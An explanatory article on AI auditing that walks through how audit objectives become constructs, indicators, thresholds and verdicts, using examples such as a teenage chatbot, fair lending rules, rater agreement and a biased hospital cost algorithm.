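# Matching the objectives of an AI audit to the metrics used to evaluate the model

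## What an AI audit sets out to show and what it measures

An AI audit is an independent assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated expectations, which may come from a law, a technical standard, a company's published policy or a principle such as fairness. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, add two conditions. The auditor must examine a concrete target, ideally one connected to a system in real use, and must do so for the sake of accountability, so that the findings can inform a judgement with consequences. Their definition therefore excludes an abstract study of bias in a model that researchers trained for the experiment. It also excludes a check by the engineers who built the system, which Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, would rather call an evaluation or an assurance exercise.

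A separate unit of the developer's organisation carries out an internal audit. An outsider, such as a specialist firm, a university group or a newspaper, carries out an external audit. A regulatory audit is one that a law or a public authority requires, as New York City's law on automated hiring tools does. Researchers define these categories differently. Birhane and colleagues count a consultancy under contract to the developer as internal, while *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists recognised audit firms among the external auditors. Internal auditors usually have better access to data and staff than external auditors, but they also have more reasons to soften a finding.

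### From objective to verdict

An auditor cannot observe safety or fairness directly and has to infer them from behaviour, such as the replies a chatbot gives or the applicants a hiring tool rejects. This inference is a chain of five links, which the table sets out for an invented audit of a chatbot for teenagers.

| Link | Meaning | The teenage chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the auditor wants to establish | The chatbot does not harm its teenage users |
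| Construct | The quality named in the objective, which nobody can observe directly | Safety for teenagers |
| Indicator | An observed quantity that serves as evidence about the construct | Refusals of harmful requests |
| Threshold | The value the indicator must reach for the objective to count as met | At least 95 refusals in 100 |
| Verdict | The auditor's conclusion | "Safe for teenagers" |

The auditor writes 100 harmful requests, sends each as a single message with no prior conversation, and counts 98 refusals. The metric (the formula that turns observations into a number) is the refusal rate, or refused requests divided by all test requests. The result, 98%, clears the threshold, so the auditor declares the chatbot safe for teenagers.

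The inference can fail as early as the step from objective to construct, before the auditor collects any data. An auditor who takes "safe" to mean "does not answer harmful requests" has defined the construct too narrowly, because a chatbot may harm a fifteen-year-old who never requests anything forbidden. It might agree that skipping meals is a form of discipline, or keep a lonely user talking until three in the morning.

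Choosing an indicator for the construct raises another problem, because a refusal is sometimes the harmful reply. A teenager who asks how many painkillers are dangerous because a friend has just swallowed a packet needs an answer, but a refusal would raise the score. The auditor also sends single messages, while teenagers use a chatbot over weeks, in their own slang, and worrying subjects emerge slowly. *Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (2026) treats this as a general limit of audits that use inputs chosen by the auditor, since they do not evaluate a system in its normal context of use. The paper proposes a "contextual audit", in which the inputs follow users' actual practices and the auditor judges the outputs in the setting where people use them.

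If the 100 requests are a random sample of the harmful single messages that matter, two failures are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate from about 0.2% to 7%. The threshold allows 5%, so the chatbot may not meet it. With five failures in 250 requests, the observed rate would still be 2%, but the upper end of the range would drop to about 4.6%, and the auditor could claim a pass with more confidence.

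More data would not explain why 95 is the right number, though. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the European Union's AI Act, classes measuring something without setting an absolute level for acceptance as a defect. "Better than baseline" does not count as an absolute level, since the baseline may be poor.

Whether a model that clears the threshold is "safe for teenagers" also depends on how serious the two failures were and how often teenagers meet such situations in real use, and a refusal rate doesn't measure either.

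### Measuring a number correctly and measuring the right thing

Suppose a second team repeats the test on the same chatbot and also counts 98 refusals, and two readers agree on the coding of every transcript. The refusal rate is then reliable, meaning that anyone who follows the procedure will get the same result. The objections above still apply because they concern the rate's construct validity, which is how well it measures the intended quality, in this case safety.

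Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, use public data on self-driving cars to show the difference between compliance data and evaluation. California's historical reporting rules required companies testing these cars on public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions on which the automated system hands over control or a test driver takes it. Even if companies report every disengagement accurately, the rates don't show whose cars are safer, because they depend on the roads as well as the software. One developer may test on quiet suburban streets and another in a crowded city centre. California's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of each company's activity that are unsuited to direct comparison between companies.

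Federal crash reports have a different gap. They give the number of crashes but not the miles driven, and a company that drives more will tend to report more crashes. Lin and colleagues conclude that a metric can be consistent and accurate and still fail to identify the capability the evaluator wants to compare. They recommend that evaluators write down, before interpreting such data, which capability the claim is about, which outcome is used as a proxy for it, how much opportunity there was for that outcome to occur and under what conditions, how the data were produced, and what is being compared. Their argument is based on one industry and includes no new measurements, but it applies easily to the chatbot, where "refuses single harmful messages from an adult auditor" and "does not harm teenagers" differ in both outcome and conditions.

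The distinction also matters for the question that an auditor agrees to answer. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), a guidance page from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), distinguishes checking whether a system performs as its developer claims from examining it against criteria independent of those claims. Checking claims is practical because it lends itself to a yes-or-no finding, and consumer protection law often provides a remedy if a claim is false. But if the chatbot's developer claims only a refusal rate of 98%, an auditor can fully confirm that claim and learn very little about teenagers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for audits of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to be able to define metrics and criteria themselves, instead of only validating the company's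 chosen approach.

### The model, the product and the organisation

In the invented case, "the chatbot" could mean the model, the product or the organisation. The model is the trained program that turns text into a reply. The product is what the teenager opens on a phone, which combines the model with the operator's standing instructions, content filters, a memory of earlier conversations, and perhaps an age check and a link to a crisis line. The organisation is the company that decides what to release, reads the complaints and fixes faults. *Auditing large language models* (2023) proposed separate, coordinated audits of all three, called model, application and governance audits respectively.

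They need separate evidence because a finding about one does not transfer to the others. If the auditor sent the 100 requests straight to the model, the product may well do better, since a filter could catch the two replies that slipped through, but it may also do worse. Brundage and colleagues point out that a seemingly modest change, such as a relaxed filter threshold or a new tool, can change the risks the same model carries, and that components which are safe in isolation can be unsafe together. They use the term "abstraction error" for treating an analysis of one part as sufficient to judge the overall risk. An audit can contain this error even if all its findings are correct. For instance, the auditor might test the model for paying customers while the company serves a cheaper one to free accounts, which most of the teenagers use.

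Some evidence exists only at the level of the organisation. A refusal rate cannot show whether staff must repeat the test after each update, or whether anyone has the authority to delay a release when the result is bad. Brundage and colleagues call the company as a whole the most important level of analysis, but their proposal concerns developers of frontier models and leaves out firms that only build on other people's models. *Auditing large language models* describes governance audits of those downstream firms as possible in theory but difficult to implement, because so many scattered actors build applications. If a small firm runs the chatbot for teenagers on a model it rents, neither proposal provides for an audit of that firm's governance, although the firm chooses the filters and receives the complaints.

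Auditors often evaluate only the model even when they set out to examine more. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews what it calls system integration audits, which examine how the parts of an AI system work with one another and with their surroundings. The researchers gathered 4,259 documents, mostly from academic databases in late 2024, and kept the 58 that treated integration as central. Technical performance was assessed most often, in 69% of these documents, and most of those evaluations concerned the model. Few documents assessed qualities specific to integration. Compatibility, meaning whether the connections between parts are coordinated, appeared in 10.3%, and oversight, meaning whether someone has clear authority over decisions, in 6.9%.

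Davis and colleagues report that many of the 58 documents equate model metrics with the performance of the whole system. Their example is a 2025 study in which DeGrave and others claim to audit systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but measure only model-level quantities such as sensitivity, the share of actual melanomas that the model flags. Suppose a model flags 90 of 100 melanomas, dermatologists dismiss 30 of those flags as false alarms, and nobody finds the remaining ten. The model's sensitivity is 90%, but patients depend on the detection rate of the model and doctors together, which is 60%.

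The review doesn't include a count of the documents that make this mistake, so we can't tell from it how common the mistake is among AI audits in general. But the reviewers selected these documents because they looked beyond the model, so we would expect the mistake to be at least as common elsewhere. Rismani and colleagues (2025), cited in the review, found that more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. Davis and colleagues compare this with aviation, where the practice is stricter. To certify an aircraft, auditors need evidence from the same level as the requirement, so a requirement on the whole system calls for a test of the whole system.

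### Who asks for the evidence

The EU's AI Act makes the most extensive legal demands. For systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or medical diagnosis, Verma and colleagues list duties of risk management, data governance, technical documentation and record-keeping, and a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the system meets the requirements. In certain cases, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by an EU member state, carries out that check. The Act also requires developers to test high-risk systems against predefined metrics and thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose. *ComplianceAtlas* links Articles 9 and 15 of the Act to faults such as using the wrong type of accuracy metric, for example applying a formula for errors in numerical forecasts to a system that generates text. The testing requirement rules out plainly unsuitable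 metrics but leaves many that look suitable. Davis and colleagues find that the Act offers little guidance on where in a system to audit, who should take part and which qualities to evaluate.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Organisations that follow it choose their own metrics for the risks they have identified and review whether those metrics are appropriate.

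Government audit offices also ask for evidence. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, published a framework for federal agencies and the auditors who assess their AI systems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) separates the performance of components from the performance of the system as a whole. It also gives auditors questions to ask an agency: what justifies the metrics it selected, who was responsible for developing them, and how consistent they are with the agency's goals. These are also the right questions for the teenage chatbot, but the framework does not answer them because, in GAO's view, the metrics depend on the particular use and should map to the outcomes the agency wants.

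None of these documents specifies which metric to use for which goal, partly because the choice is not purely technical. NTIA notes that testers face technical questions about how to detect unlawful discrimination, but that what counts as problematic discrimination is a normative question that has to be settled under the law and norms of each field, such as housing or employment. Evaluations may also be needed before standards exist, in which case, according to NTIA, evaluators will have to earn trust through their own criteria and methods.

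## Turning an objective into something measurable

Since laws and standards rarely prescribe a metric, an auditor has to derive one from the objective, in steps that someone else can check.

1. Name the harm and the people who bear it. "The chatbot is unsafe" is too vague to test, while "a fifteen-year-old who mentions skipping meals gets encouragement" describes an event that an auditor can look for.
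2. Choose an interpretation of the value in the objective. A fair chatbot might be one that serves every group equally well, or one that serves no group badly.
3. Break that interpretation into parts that somebody can observe.
4. Pick a metric and a threshold for each part.
5. Record each choice in a trace table, with the reason for it and the person who approved it.

The trace table has a precedent in aerospace, where engineers track how each product requirement relates to its source and to the design. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) recommends learning from this practice because AI developers may never have written down their requirements, in which case nobody can trace a model's output back to a requirement.

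Teams make value judgments early in these steps. Raji and colleagues imagine a tool that screens for child abuse. If it wrongly flags a family, the authorities may separate parents and children who could have recovered together. If it misses a case, a child may die. They argue that deciding which error to reduce first is a question of values, and that a team cannot answer it without stating its values.

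### From concept to conception to metric

In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) explain how to justify such a choice. They borrow from conceptual engineering, a branch of philosophy that evaluates and improves concepts, as astronomers did when they redefined "planet". In their terms, a concept is a general value such as justice, and a conception is one specific interpretation of it, such as retributive or procedural justice.

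To get from a concept to a conception, the auditor asks why the concept is valuable to have. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp call the answer the concept's normative function, which may differ from how a society actually uses it. They propose that the function of fairness is to guide how people deal with one another, to promote harmony and trust. The auditor then picks the conception that best serves this function in the setting being audited. That might be consistent procedure in a court and equitable access to care in a hospital.

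To turn a conception into a metric, the auditor divides it into measurable elements and justifies each one. For equitable distribution in healthcare, access to medical resources clearly belongs among the elements, but patients' income may not. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp would then weight the elements, justify the weights, and combine the elements into a composite metric. A good result on one element of a composite can hide a bad result on another, so where every element is essential, it is safer to give each its own threshold.

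Some concepts have to be split before they can be measured. An employer who hires by lottery gives everyone the same chance, but most people would still find the procedure unfair because it ignores merit. Fairness in hiring therefore needs at least two sub-concepts, one for how jobs are distributed and one for how the decision is made. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest measuring the second partly by whether the people selected perform well. They also warn against splits that don't correspond to any real difference, such as defining separate kinds of justice for procedures whose names start with A to M and with N to Z.

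Even if an auditor reports every available metric, as in the "model cards" that some developers publish with their models, someone still has to decide whether the results are acceptable. Suppose one lending model approves men and women at the same rate but makes more bad loans to women, while another has equal rates of bad loans but approves fewer women. The bank can't determine which model to use from the metrics alone. It also can't demand good results on every metric, because in nearly all realistic cases the common fairness metrics can't all be satisfied at once.

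In insurance, the right metric depends on the conception of solidarity. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp discuss work by Baumann and Loi, who take the function of insurance to be solidarity and distinguish risk solidarity, in which everyone shares all risks equally, from chance solidarity, in which people who face similar risks share the cost of bad luck. If one group of drivers causes average claims of $400 a year and another $600, and the groups are the same size, risk solidarity implies a premium of $500 for everyone. Chance solidarity implies premiums of $400 and $600, so an insurer that follows it perfectly would fail a test for equal average premiums. The auditor should instead check that people who pay the same premium have the same expected claims, whichever group they belong to.

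### The bank loan

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's main example is a bank that uses a model to grant or refuse loans. The auditor could compare approval rates or false-positive rates between groups. The false-positive rate here is the share of would-be defaulters whom the bank approves.

They take their conception of fairness from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if there is fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities most benefit the least advantaged. Following an earlier paper by Buijsman, they infer that the auditor should choose the metric that best tracks the finances of the worst-off group. Since a default damages an applicant's finances far more than any other outcome, they conclude that equal false-positive rates matter more than equal approval rates. The same reasoning gives different answers in other domains.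 In medical diagnosis, a missed illness may be the most harmful error. In hiring, equality of opportunity comes first, so the auditor should test whether applicants' social background affects their chances.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) simulated how a bank's lending rules affect borrowers' credit scores. It used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 to estimate how scores were distributed among black and white people and how often people with a given score repaid their debts. In the simulation, a repaid loan raised the borrower's score by 75 points and a default lowered it by 150, so a loan raised the borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment exceeded two-thirds. The bank maximised its profit, either without restrictions or under one of two fairness rules. One rule required equal approval rates for the two groups. The other required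 equal true-positive rates, meaning that the bank approves the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group.

When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates lowered the average score of the black group. To match the approval rate of the much larger white group, the bank made many loans to black applicants who were unlikely to repay. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank was more cautious with everyone, and equal approval rates did not lower the black group's average score. Equal true-positive rates and unconstrained profit maximisation never lowered it in these simulations.

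Liu and colleagues did not simulate equal false-positive rates, the metric that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend. An invented example shows what requiring equal rates might do. In group A, 40 of every 100 applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and the other 60 have a 40% chance. Group B makes up 82% of all applicants, and 80 of every 100 in it have a 90% chance of repaying and the other 20 a 40% chance. A default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, and credit scores change as in Liu and colleagues' simulation.

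With no fairness constraint, the bank approves only the applicants with a 90% chance of repaying. If approval rates must be equal, it profits most by approving 80% of both groups, which adds 40 risky loans in group A. If false-positive rates must be equal, it adds 20. The table gives the average change in credit score across all applicants in group A, first if a refusal does the applicant no harm and then if it does as much harm as losing 70 points.

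| Rule for the bank | Loans per 100 applicants in group A | Average change if refusal costs nothing | Average change if refusal costs 70 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 40 | +21 | −21 |
| Equal false-positive rates | 60 | +9 | −19 |
| Equal approval rates | 80 | −3 | −17 |

If being refused a loan does applicants no harm, equal false-positive rates are better for group A than equal approval rates, as Buijsman and Veluwenkamp argue. But group A would then do even better with no fairness rule, and Rawls cared more about how well off the worst-off are than about equal error rates. Equal false-positive rates also leave defaults unequal, with 16 of every 100 applicants defaulting in group A and 8 in group B, because twice as many people in group A would be unable to repay.

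Buijsman and Veluwenkamp think it very likely that equal false-positive rates also maximise the welfare of the disadvantaged group, but they acknowledge that these rates may not. In that case they would use the group's financial position itself as the metric. Liu and colleagues describe a lending rule of this kind, in which the bank maximises the disadvantaged group's average score gain and accepts a limited loss of profit. The bank would need a good model of how loans affect borrowers.

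The argument fails if wrongful denial does enough harm. In the last column of the table, the ranking reverses and equal approval rates become the best of the three rules for group A. Liu and colleagues assumed that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged, reasoning that the real effect is small compared with that of a default, though they also give a formula for including it. But a credit score is a narrow measure of someone's finances. A refused applicant may lose a home or a business, or borrow from a more expensive lender. If refusal does as much harm as losing 70 points, a loan is the better outcome for anyone with more than about a 36% chance of repaying.

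Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, adapted the same lending model and counted refusal as the burden on the applicant. They also drew on Rawls and aimed to reduce this burden for the worse-off group. When they counted every refusal, the burden equalled the group's refusal rate, which brings their version of Rawls close to the approval rates that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp had rejected. On credit-score data, they found that once loans had changed people's scores, policies that gave little weight to fairness could be worse than fairer ones for the bank, for applicants or for both. They assumed that default placed no burden on the applicant at the time of the decision, though it lowered the score used for the next decision.

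Both pairs of assumptions are one-sided, and the choice between them determines the metric. Before choosing, an auditor of a real bank should find out what happened to people after a default and after a refusal. The accuracy of the bank's scores also matters. Liu and colleagues show that fairness rules are less likely to do harm if a bank underestimates how well the disadvantaged group repays, because it then lends that group too little.

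### Starting from damage, or from the people affected

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) starts from the damage a system could do, whereas Buijsman and Veluwenkamp start from the meaning of a value. The guideline, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, covers six dimensions of trustworthiness, including fairness, transparency and reliability. For each dimension, the assessor estimates the damage a malfunction could cause and rates the need for protection as low, medium or high. If the rating is low, the assessor doesn't examine that dimension further. An assessor can ignore fairness, for example, in an industrial application that processes no personal data and hardly affects people. Reliability can never get a low rating, because if errors did not matter, a program that produced random outputs would do just as well.

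If the rating is medium or high, the assessor identifies the specific risks and writes objectives that describe how much remaining risk is acceptable. These objectives lead to criteria, which are quantitative where possible. Poretschkin and colleagues set no universal minimum values, since a threshold that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. A program that suggests how to complete handwritten words can make mistakes that would be unacceptable in one that verifies signatures on contracts. The assessor therefore has to define a target interval for each metric and show that it suits the application. The assessor then uses evidence about the data, the model, its surroundings and its operation to judge each risk.

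This procedure helps more with priorities and thresholds than Buijsman and Veluwenkamp do, but they explain more fully what a justification for a metric would look like. An assessor using the catalogue also has to supply that justification.

Other auditors begin with a list of the people affected. *The algorithm audit* (Brown, Davidovic and Hasan, 2021) pairs these stakeholders' interests with features of the system in a table called a relevancy matrix. Each cell shows how much a poor result on that feature would threaten that interest. The paper's example is a fictional program that grades students' essays.

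| Student's interest | Societal bias | Transparency of data use and collection |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Low relevance | High relevance |
| Non-discrimination | High relevance | Medium relevance |

Secrecy about what happens to the essays is a major threat to privacy, whereas biased grades pose little threat to it. Secrecy is also somewhat relevant to discrimination, because the vendor may use students' essays to update the program and so compound an existing bias. Brown and colleagues want auditors to judge relevance without looking at the test results, so that separate teams can do the testing and the relevance judgments, and so that circular reasoning is exposed. The auditor then reports a performance score and a relevance score for each cell, and looks for cells with low performance and high relevance.

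The next step depends on the audit's purpose. A regulator considers only the interests it has authority to protect. A company managing its own risks needs a detailed explanation of every result that reveals a problem, so that it can fix it. Brown and colleagues stress that "students" are not a uniform group, so an auditor may have to list students of colour, for example, separately. What they call metrics, such as explainability or societal bias, are mostly constructs that still need indicators, and they acknowledge that the scoring rubrics need much more work.

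The audit firm of Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, uses a similar grid, the ethical matrix. According to the slides *Algorithm Audits* (2025), the auditor asks stakeholders inside and outside the company for their concrete legal or ethical concerns, enters them in the grid and uses colours to mark the most serious. Only those key risks get statistical tests and plans for remedies. The firm then specifies what data each metric needs, who will measure it, and whether the target is absolute or relative.

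Its case study is a legal settlement between the US government and Meta over housing advertisements, which Meta's system had displayed unequally by race and gender. The metric compares the people eligible to see an advertisement with the people who saw it, using the earth mover's distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to shift to match the other. If half of the eligible audience are women but only 40% of the viewers are, the distance is 10 percentage points. The targets tightened over time, and an independent monitor checked the results.

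O'Neil's firm leaves part of the value judgement until after the measurement. If outcomes differ greatly between groups, the parties negotiate over whether a valid factor explains the gap. The auditor adjusts for any factor they accept and measures again, repeating this as often as necessary. A large gap that no valid factor explains counts as unfair. This is practical when stakeholders cannot agree in advance on what fairness means, but a company that already knows the results has an incentive to argue for whichever factor makes the gap disappear. Recording the acceptable factors before measuring would limit this problem.

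### A completed trace table

The table below applies the five steps to the invented chatbot for teenagers. All the thresholds are illustrative.

| Objective | Construct, as interpreted | Indicator | Data | Threshold | Reason for the choice | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers who write in a second language get adequate help | Fairness: no group gets poor help | Share of messages about distress that get an adequate reply, by group | 1,000 messages from consenting users, 500 per group; two youth counsellors rate each reply | At least 95% in each group | Equally poor help would protect nobody | Head of product, after consulting a panel of teenagers |
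| The chatbot does not encourage self-harm | Safety: no encouragement, even late in a long conversation | Share of conversations with at least one encouraging reply | 600 conversations over several days, in teenagers' own slang | Upper end of the 95% confidence range below 1% | Single messages miss dangers that build up over days | Medical adviser |
| The company corrects serious faults that users report | Accountability: complaints lead to corrections | Share of serious complaints followed within 14 days by a fix that passes a retest | All serious complaints from the past year, with retest records | At least 90%, with a written reason for each exception | A closed complaint does not prove that anyone fixed the fault | Board member responsible for safety |

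The fairness row shows why the interpretation needs its own column. If 99% of fluent writers and 95% of second-language writers get adequate replies, the chatbot passes, because the company has defined fairness as a minimum standard for everyone. An auditor who defines fairness as equality would instead limit the gap between the two groups, and might fail the same chatbot. Critics can use the table to see which decision they dispute and who made it.

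The safety threshold allows an encouraging reply in only one of the 600 conversations, because two would push the upper end of the range to about 1.2%. If the company finds this too strict, it can pay for more conversations or argue for a higher limit, but it has to do so before anyone sees the results, so that it can't adjust the limit to fit them.

A table can be complete and still contain wrong choices. For instance, the counsellors may rate a reply as adequate when a distressed teenager would find it useless.

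### Who sets the objective

An auditor can follow all five steps and still approve a system that nobody should have built. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that if an audit begins after an institution has chosen the system's goal, the auditor may certify an unequal policy. Their main example is a US hospital algorithm that predicted healthcare costs instead of medical need. They call the general risk "bias laundering." Officials make a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, and auditors check the system against that target. The choice then reaches the public with an auditor's authority behind it, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

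They propose that every consequential audit should answer four questions.

1. Who defined the problem? The auditor should identify who selected the objective, what alternatives they considered and what would happen without automation, and should explain why each proxy represents the social goal.
2. Who controls the system? This covers ownership of the data, model and computing infrastructure, and whether a public body could change supplier without losing essential data or services.
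3. Who receives the benefits and bears the errors? An agency may save money by passing the work of investigation and appeal on to welfare claimants, which a comparison of error rates would miss.
4. Who can contest the decision? Affected people should be able to challenge the data, reach a responsible human and get a timely remedy. Ragnedda and Ruiu also want affected communities to influence the objective before deployment.

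Parts of this already exist. NIST's voluntary framework includes a decision on whether to go ahead with a system, and UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment covers whether using AI is justified. The EU's AI Act requires some organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assess effects on fundamental rights, but only encourages them to involve affected groups "where appropriate". Ragnedda and Ruiu would add their questions to such procedures and to public purchasing, without creating a new regulator. Their article is an opinion piece, and they do not report a trial of the four questions.

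An auditor with a narrow contract often cannot answer questions about whether a system should exist or how its target was chosen. A firm hired for New York City's required bias audit must report on bias, but the employer need not pay it to consider whether software should screen applicants at all. Limited access is another obstacle. Raji and colleagues note that external auditors may see only a model's outputs, which do not show who chose the target or what alternatives they rejected. Internal auditors' findings before launch can lead the company to abandon a system, but these auditors report to the management that chose the goal.

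There is also a case for keeping the auditor's task narrow. Brown and colleagues share the worry that technical audits ignore power, but they argue that a genuine audit must be consistent and repeatable. Two competent auditors should agree on a system's error rates, but they may reasonably disagree about whether a welfare agency should automate fraud detection at all. That decision arguably belongs to elected officials and the people affected.

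However, much of what Ragnedda and Ruiu ask for is factual and does not require the auditor to judge the goal. Even under a narrow contract, an auditor can ask who set the objective and what alternatives they considered, and record the answer, or the client's refusal to give one, in the trace table. The auditor can also word the verdict to match the task: "The model predicts healthcare costs equally well for both groups. We did not assess whether cost is a suitable basis for allocating care."

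## Testing whether an indicator measures its objective

A trace table records why an auditor chose an indicator, but the choice is still a hypothesis that data can contradict. Psychologists and education researchers measure qualities that nobody can see, such as intelligence, and they have developed tests to check whether such measurements are sound. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) adapts these tests to computer systems. It separates reliability from validity and treats validity as a matter of degree, so an auditor gathers evidence for and against an indicator without reaching a final yes or no.

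### Reliability

A statistical model rated New York City teachers by their students' test results. It gave Tim Clifford, who had taught for more than 26 years, 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Jacobs and Wallach, who take the case from O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, think it extremely unlikely that a teacher's effectiveness would change so much, so the score is probably unreliable. But some changes are real, so an auditor should repeat a measurement over a period in which the quality being measured ought to stay the same.

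Another test is to vary a detail that should not affect the indicator. The British benefits system Universal Credit added up the wages that reached a claimant's account within a one-month window. A claimant who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would then get too little in benefits. The developers could have found the fault by moving the start of the window and checking whether the calculated income changed.

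If people or language models score the replies, the auditor also has to check whether different raters agree. The raw percentage of agreement can be misleading. Suppose the two youth counsellors from the trace table rate 1,000 replies, each finds 50 of them inadequate, and they agree on 920. But two raters who each picked 50 replies at random would already agree on about 905. The usual correction divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest possible agreement beyond chance:

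(0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

Both counsellors rated the same reply inadequate in only 10 cases. An audit whose verdict depends on the number of inadequate replies could not rely on these ratings.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes minimum values for agreement statistics corrected for chance: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 if the score decides whether a system may be deployed or complies with a rule. Of the 55 papers Caban surveyed on evaluating AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), 26 reported no such statistic. Caban selected the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the share among all such papers may be different.

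Perfect agreement among raters would not make the measurement valid. Many tests of AI agents use a language model to play the customer. Caban cites a study in which an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played this role, and in which the simulation was less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Raters could agree on every transcript even though real customers would not have had those conversations.

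### Five questions about validity

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of validity. The table turns five of them into questions that an auditor can answer.

| Question | Test | Data needed | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the indicator cover the whole construct? (content validity) | List the parts of the construct with experts and affected people, then match each test item to a part | The definition and all test items | Parts with no items, or items that match no part |
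| Does it agree with other measures of the construct? (convergent validity) | Correlate it with a trusted measure that uses a different method | Both measures for the same cases | A weak correlation, or a strong one only with measures that share its method |
| Is it distinct from measures of other things? (discriminant validity) | Correlate it with measures of other qualities, such as general ability | Those measures for the same cases | It follows another quality more closely than it follows the construct |
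| Does it predict real outcomes? (predictive validity) | Compare it with outcomes that played no part in building it | Follow-up data, by group | People with equal scores have different outcomes |
| Does using it have acceptable effects? (consequential validity) | Find out what decisions people base on it and who gains or loses | Decisions, complaints and outcomes from actual use | Its use causes harm that the objective was meant to prevent |

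The other two are face validity, a first check that the results look plausible, and hypothesis validity, a check of whether the results support accepted theories about the construct. Jacobs and Wallach admit that hypothesis and predictive validity are not always clearly distinct.

COMPAS, a program used in US courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest and includes false arrests. A whole field of tests can also have gaps. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with a list of model capabilities based on the EU's AI Act. Of the questions relevant to regulation, 61.6% concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and none concerned self-replication or evading human oversight.

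An auditor should also look for agreement with a different kind of measure. COMPAS scores, for example, would probably correlate with those of other programs that count arrests, because they share the same flaw. Comparing scores with independent judgments is more informative. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, got a low score from a model like the one that rated Clifford, despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her students' parents. This disagreement gives the auditor a specific case to investigate, though it doesn't prove that the model was wrong.

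To test distinctness, the auditor needs to know what else could produce a high score. The youth counsellors might prefer long replies, for example. If their ratings correlate more strongly with length than with teenagers' reports of whether a reply helped, the audit mostly measures length. But some correlation with other qualities is expected. Jacobs and Wallach point out that a measure of socioeconomic status in the United States should correlate with race, because the two are related, and that a correlation of zero would be suspicious.

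Predictive validity differs from the accuracy that developers usually report. A developer might show that a model predicts the next year's medical costs for patients who were not in its training data. If the construct is medical need, the auditor has to check whether the predictions also match an outcome that the developer did not use to build the model, such as the patients' later health.

Jacobs and Wallach count the effects of using a measurement as part of its validity. They follow the psychologist Samuel Messick, who held that using a measurement shapes how people understand the construct. One could object that a correct measurement remains correct when someone misuses it, but this dispute matters little to an auditor, because an audit judges an indicator in a particular use. For example, a measurement of a person's standing height may be accurate and still be the wrong basis for placing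 a kitchen counter if that person uses a wheelchair.

### The hospital algorithm

The hospital algorithm that Ragnedda and Ruiu use as their main example failed several of these tests, although it predicted what its developers designed it to predict. US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

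*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from one year to calculate a risk score for the next. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether the patients would benefit from it. The score was supposed to reflect medical need, but the algorithm predicted healthcare costs.

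The researchers had the risk scores, medical records and costs of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, from 2013 to 2015. They asked whether patients with the same score were equally ill, whatever their race. In their notation, an unbiased score satisfies

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

where R is the risk score, Y is the outcome of interest and E is the average. With health as Y, the equation did not hold. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. The cause was unequal access to care. When two people are equally ill and one of them sees doctors less often, that person costs less, and the algorithm predicts a lower need.

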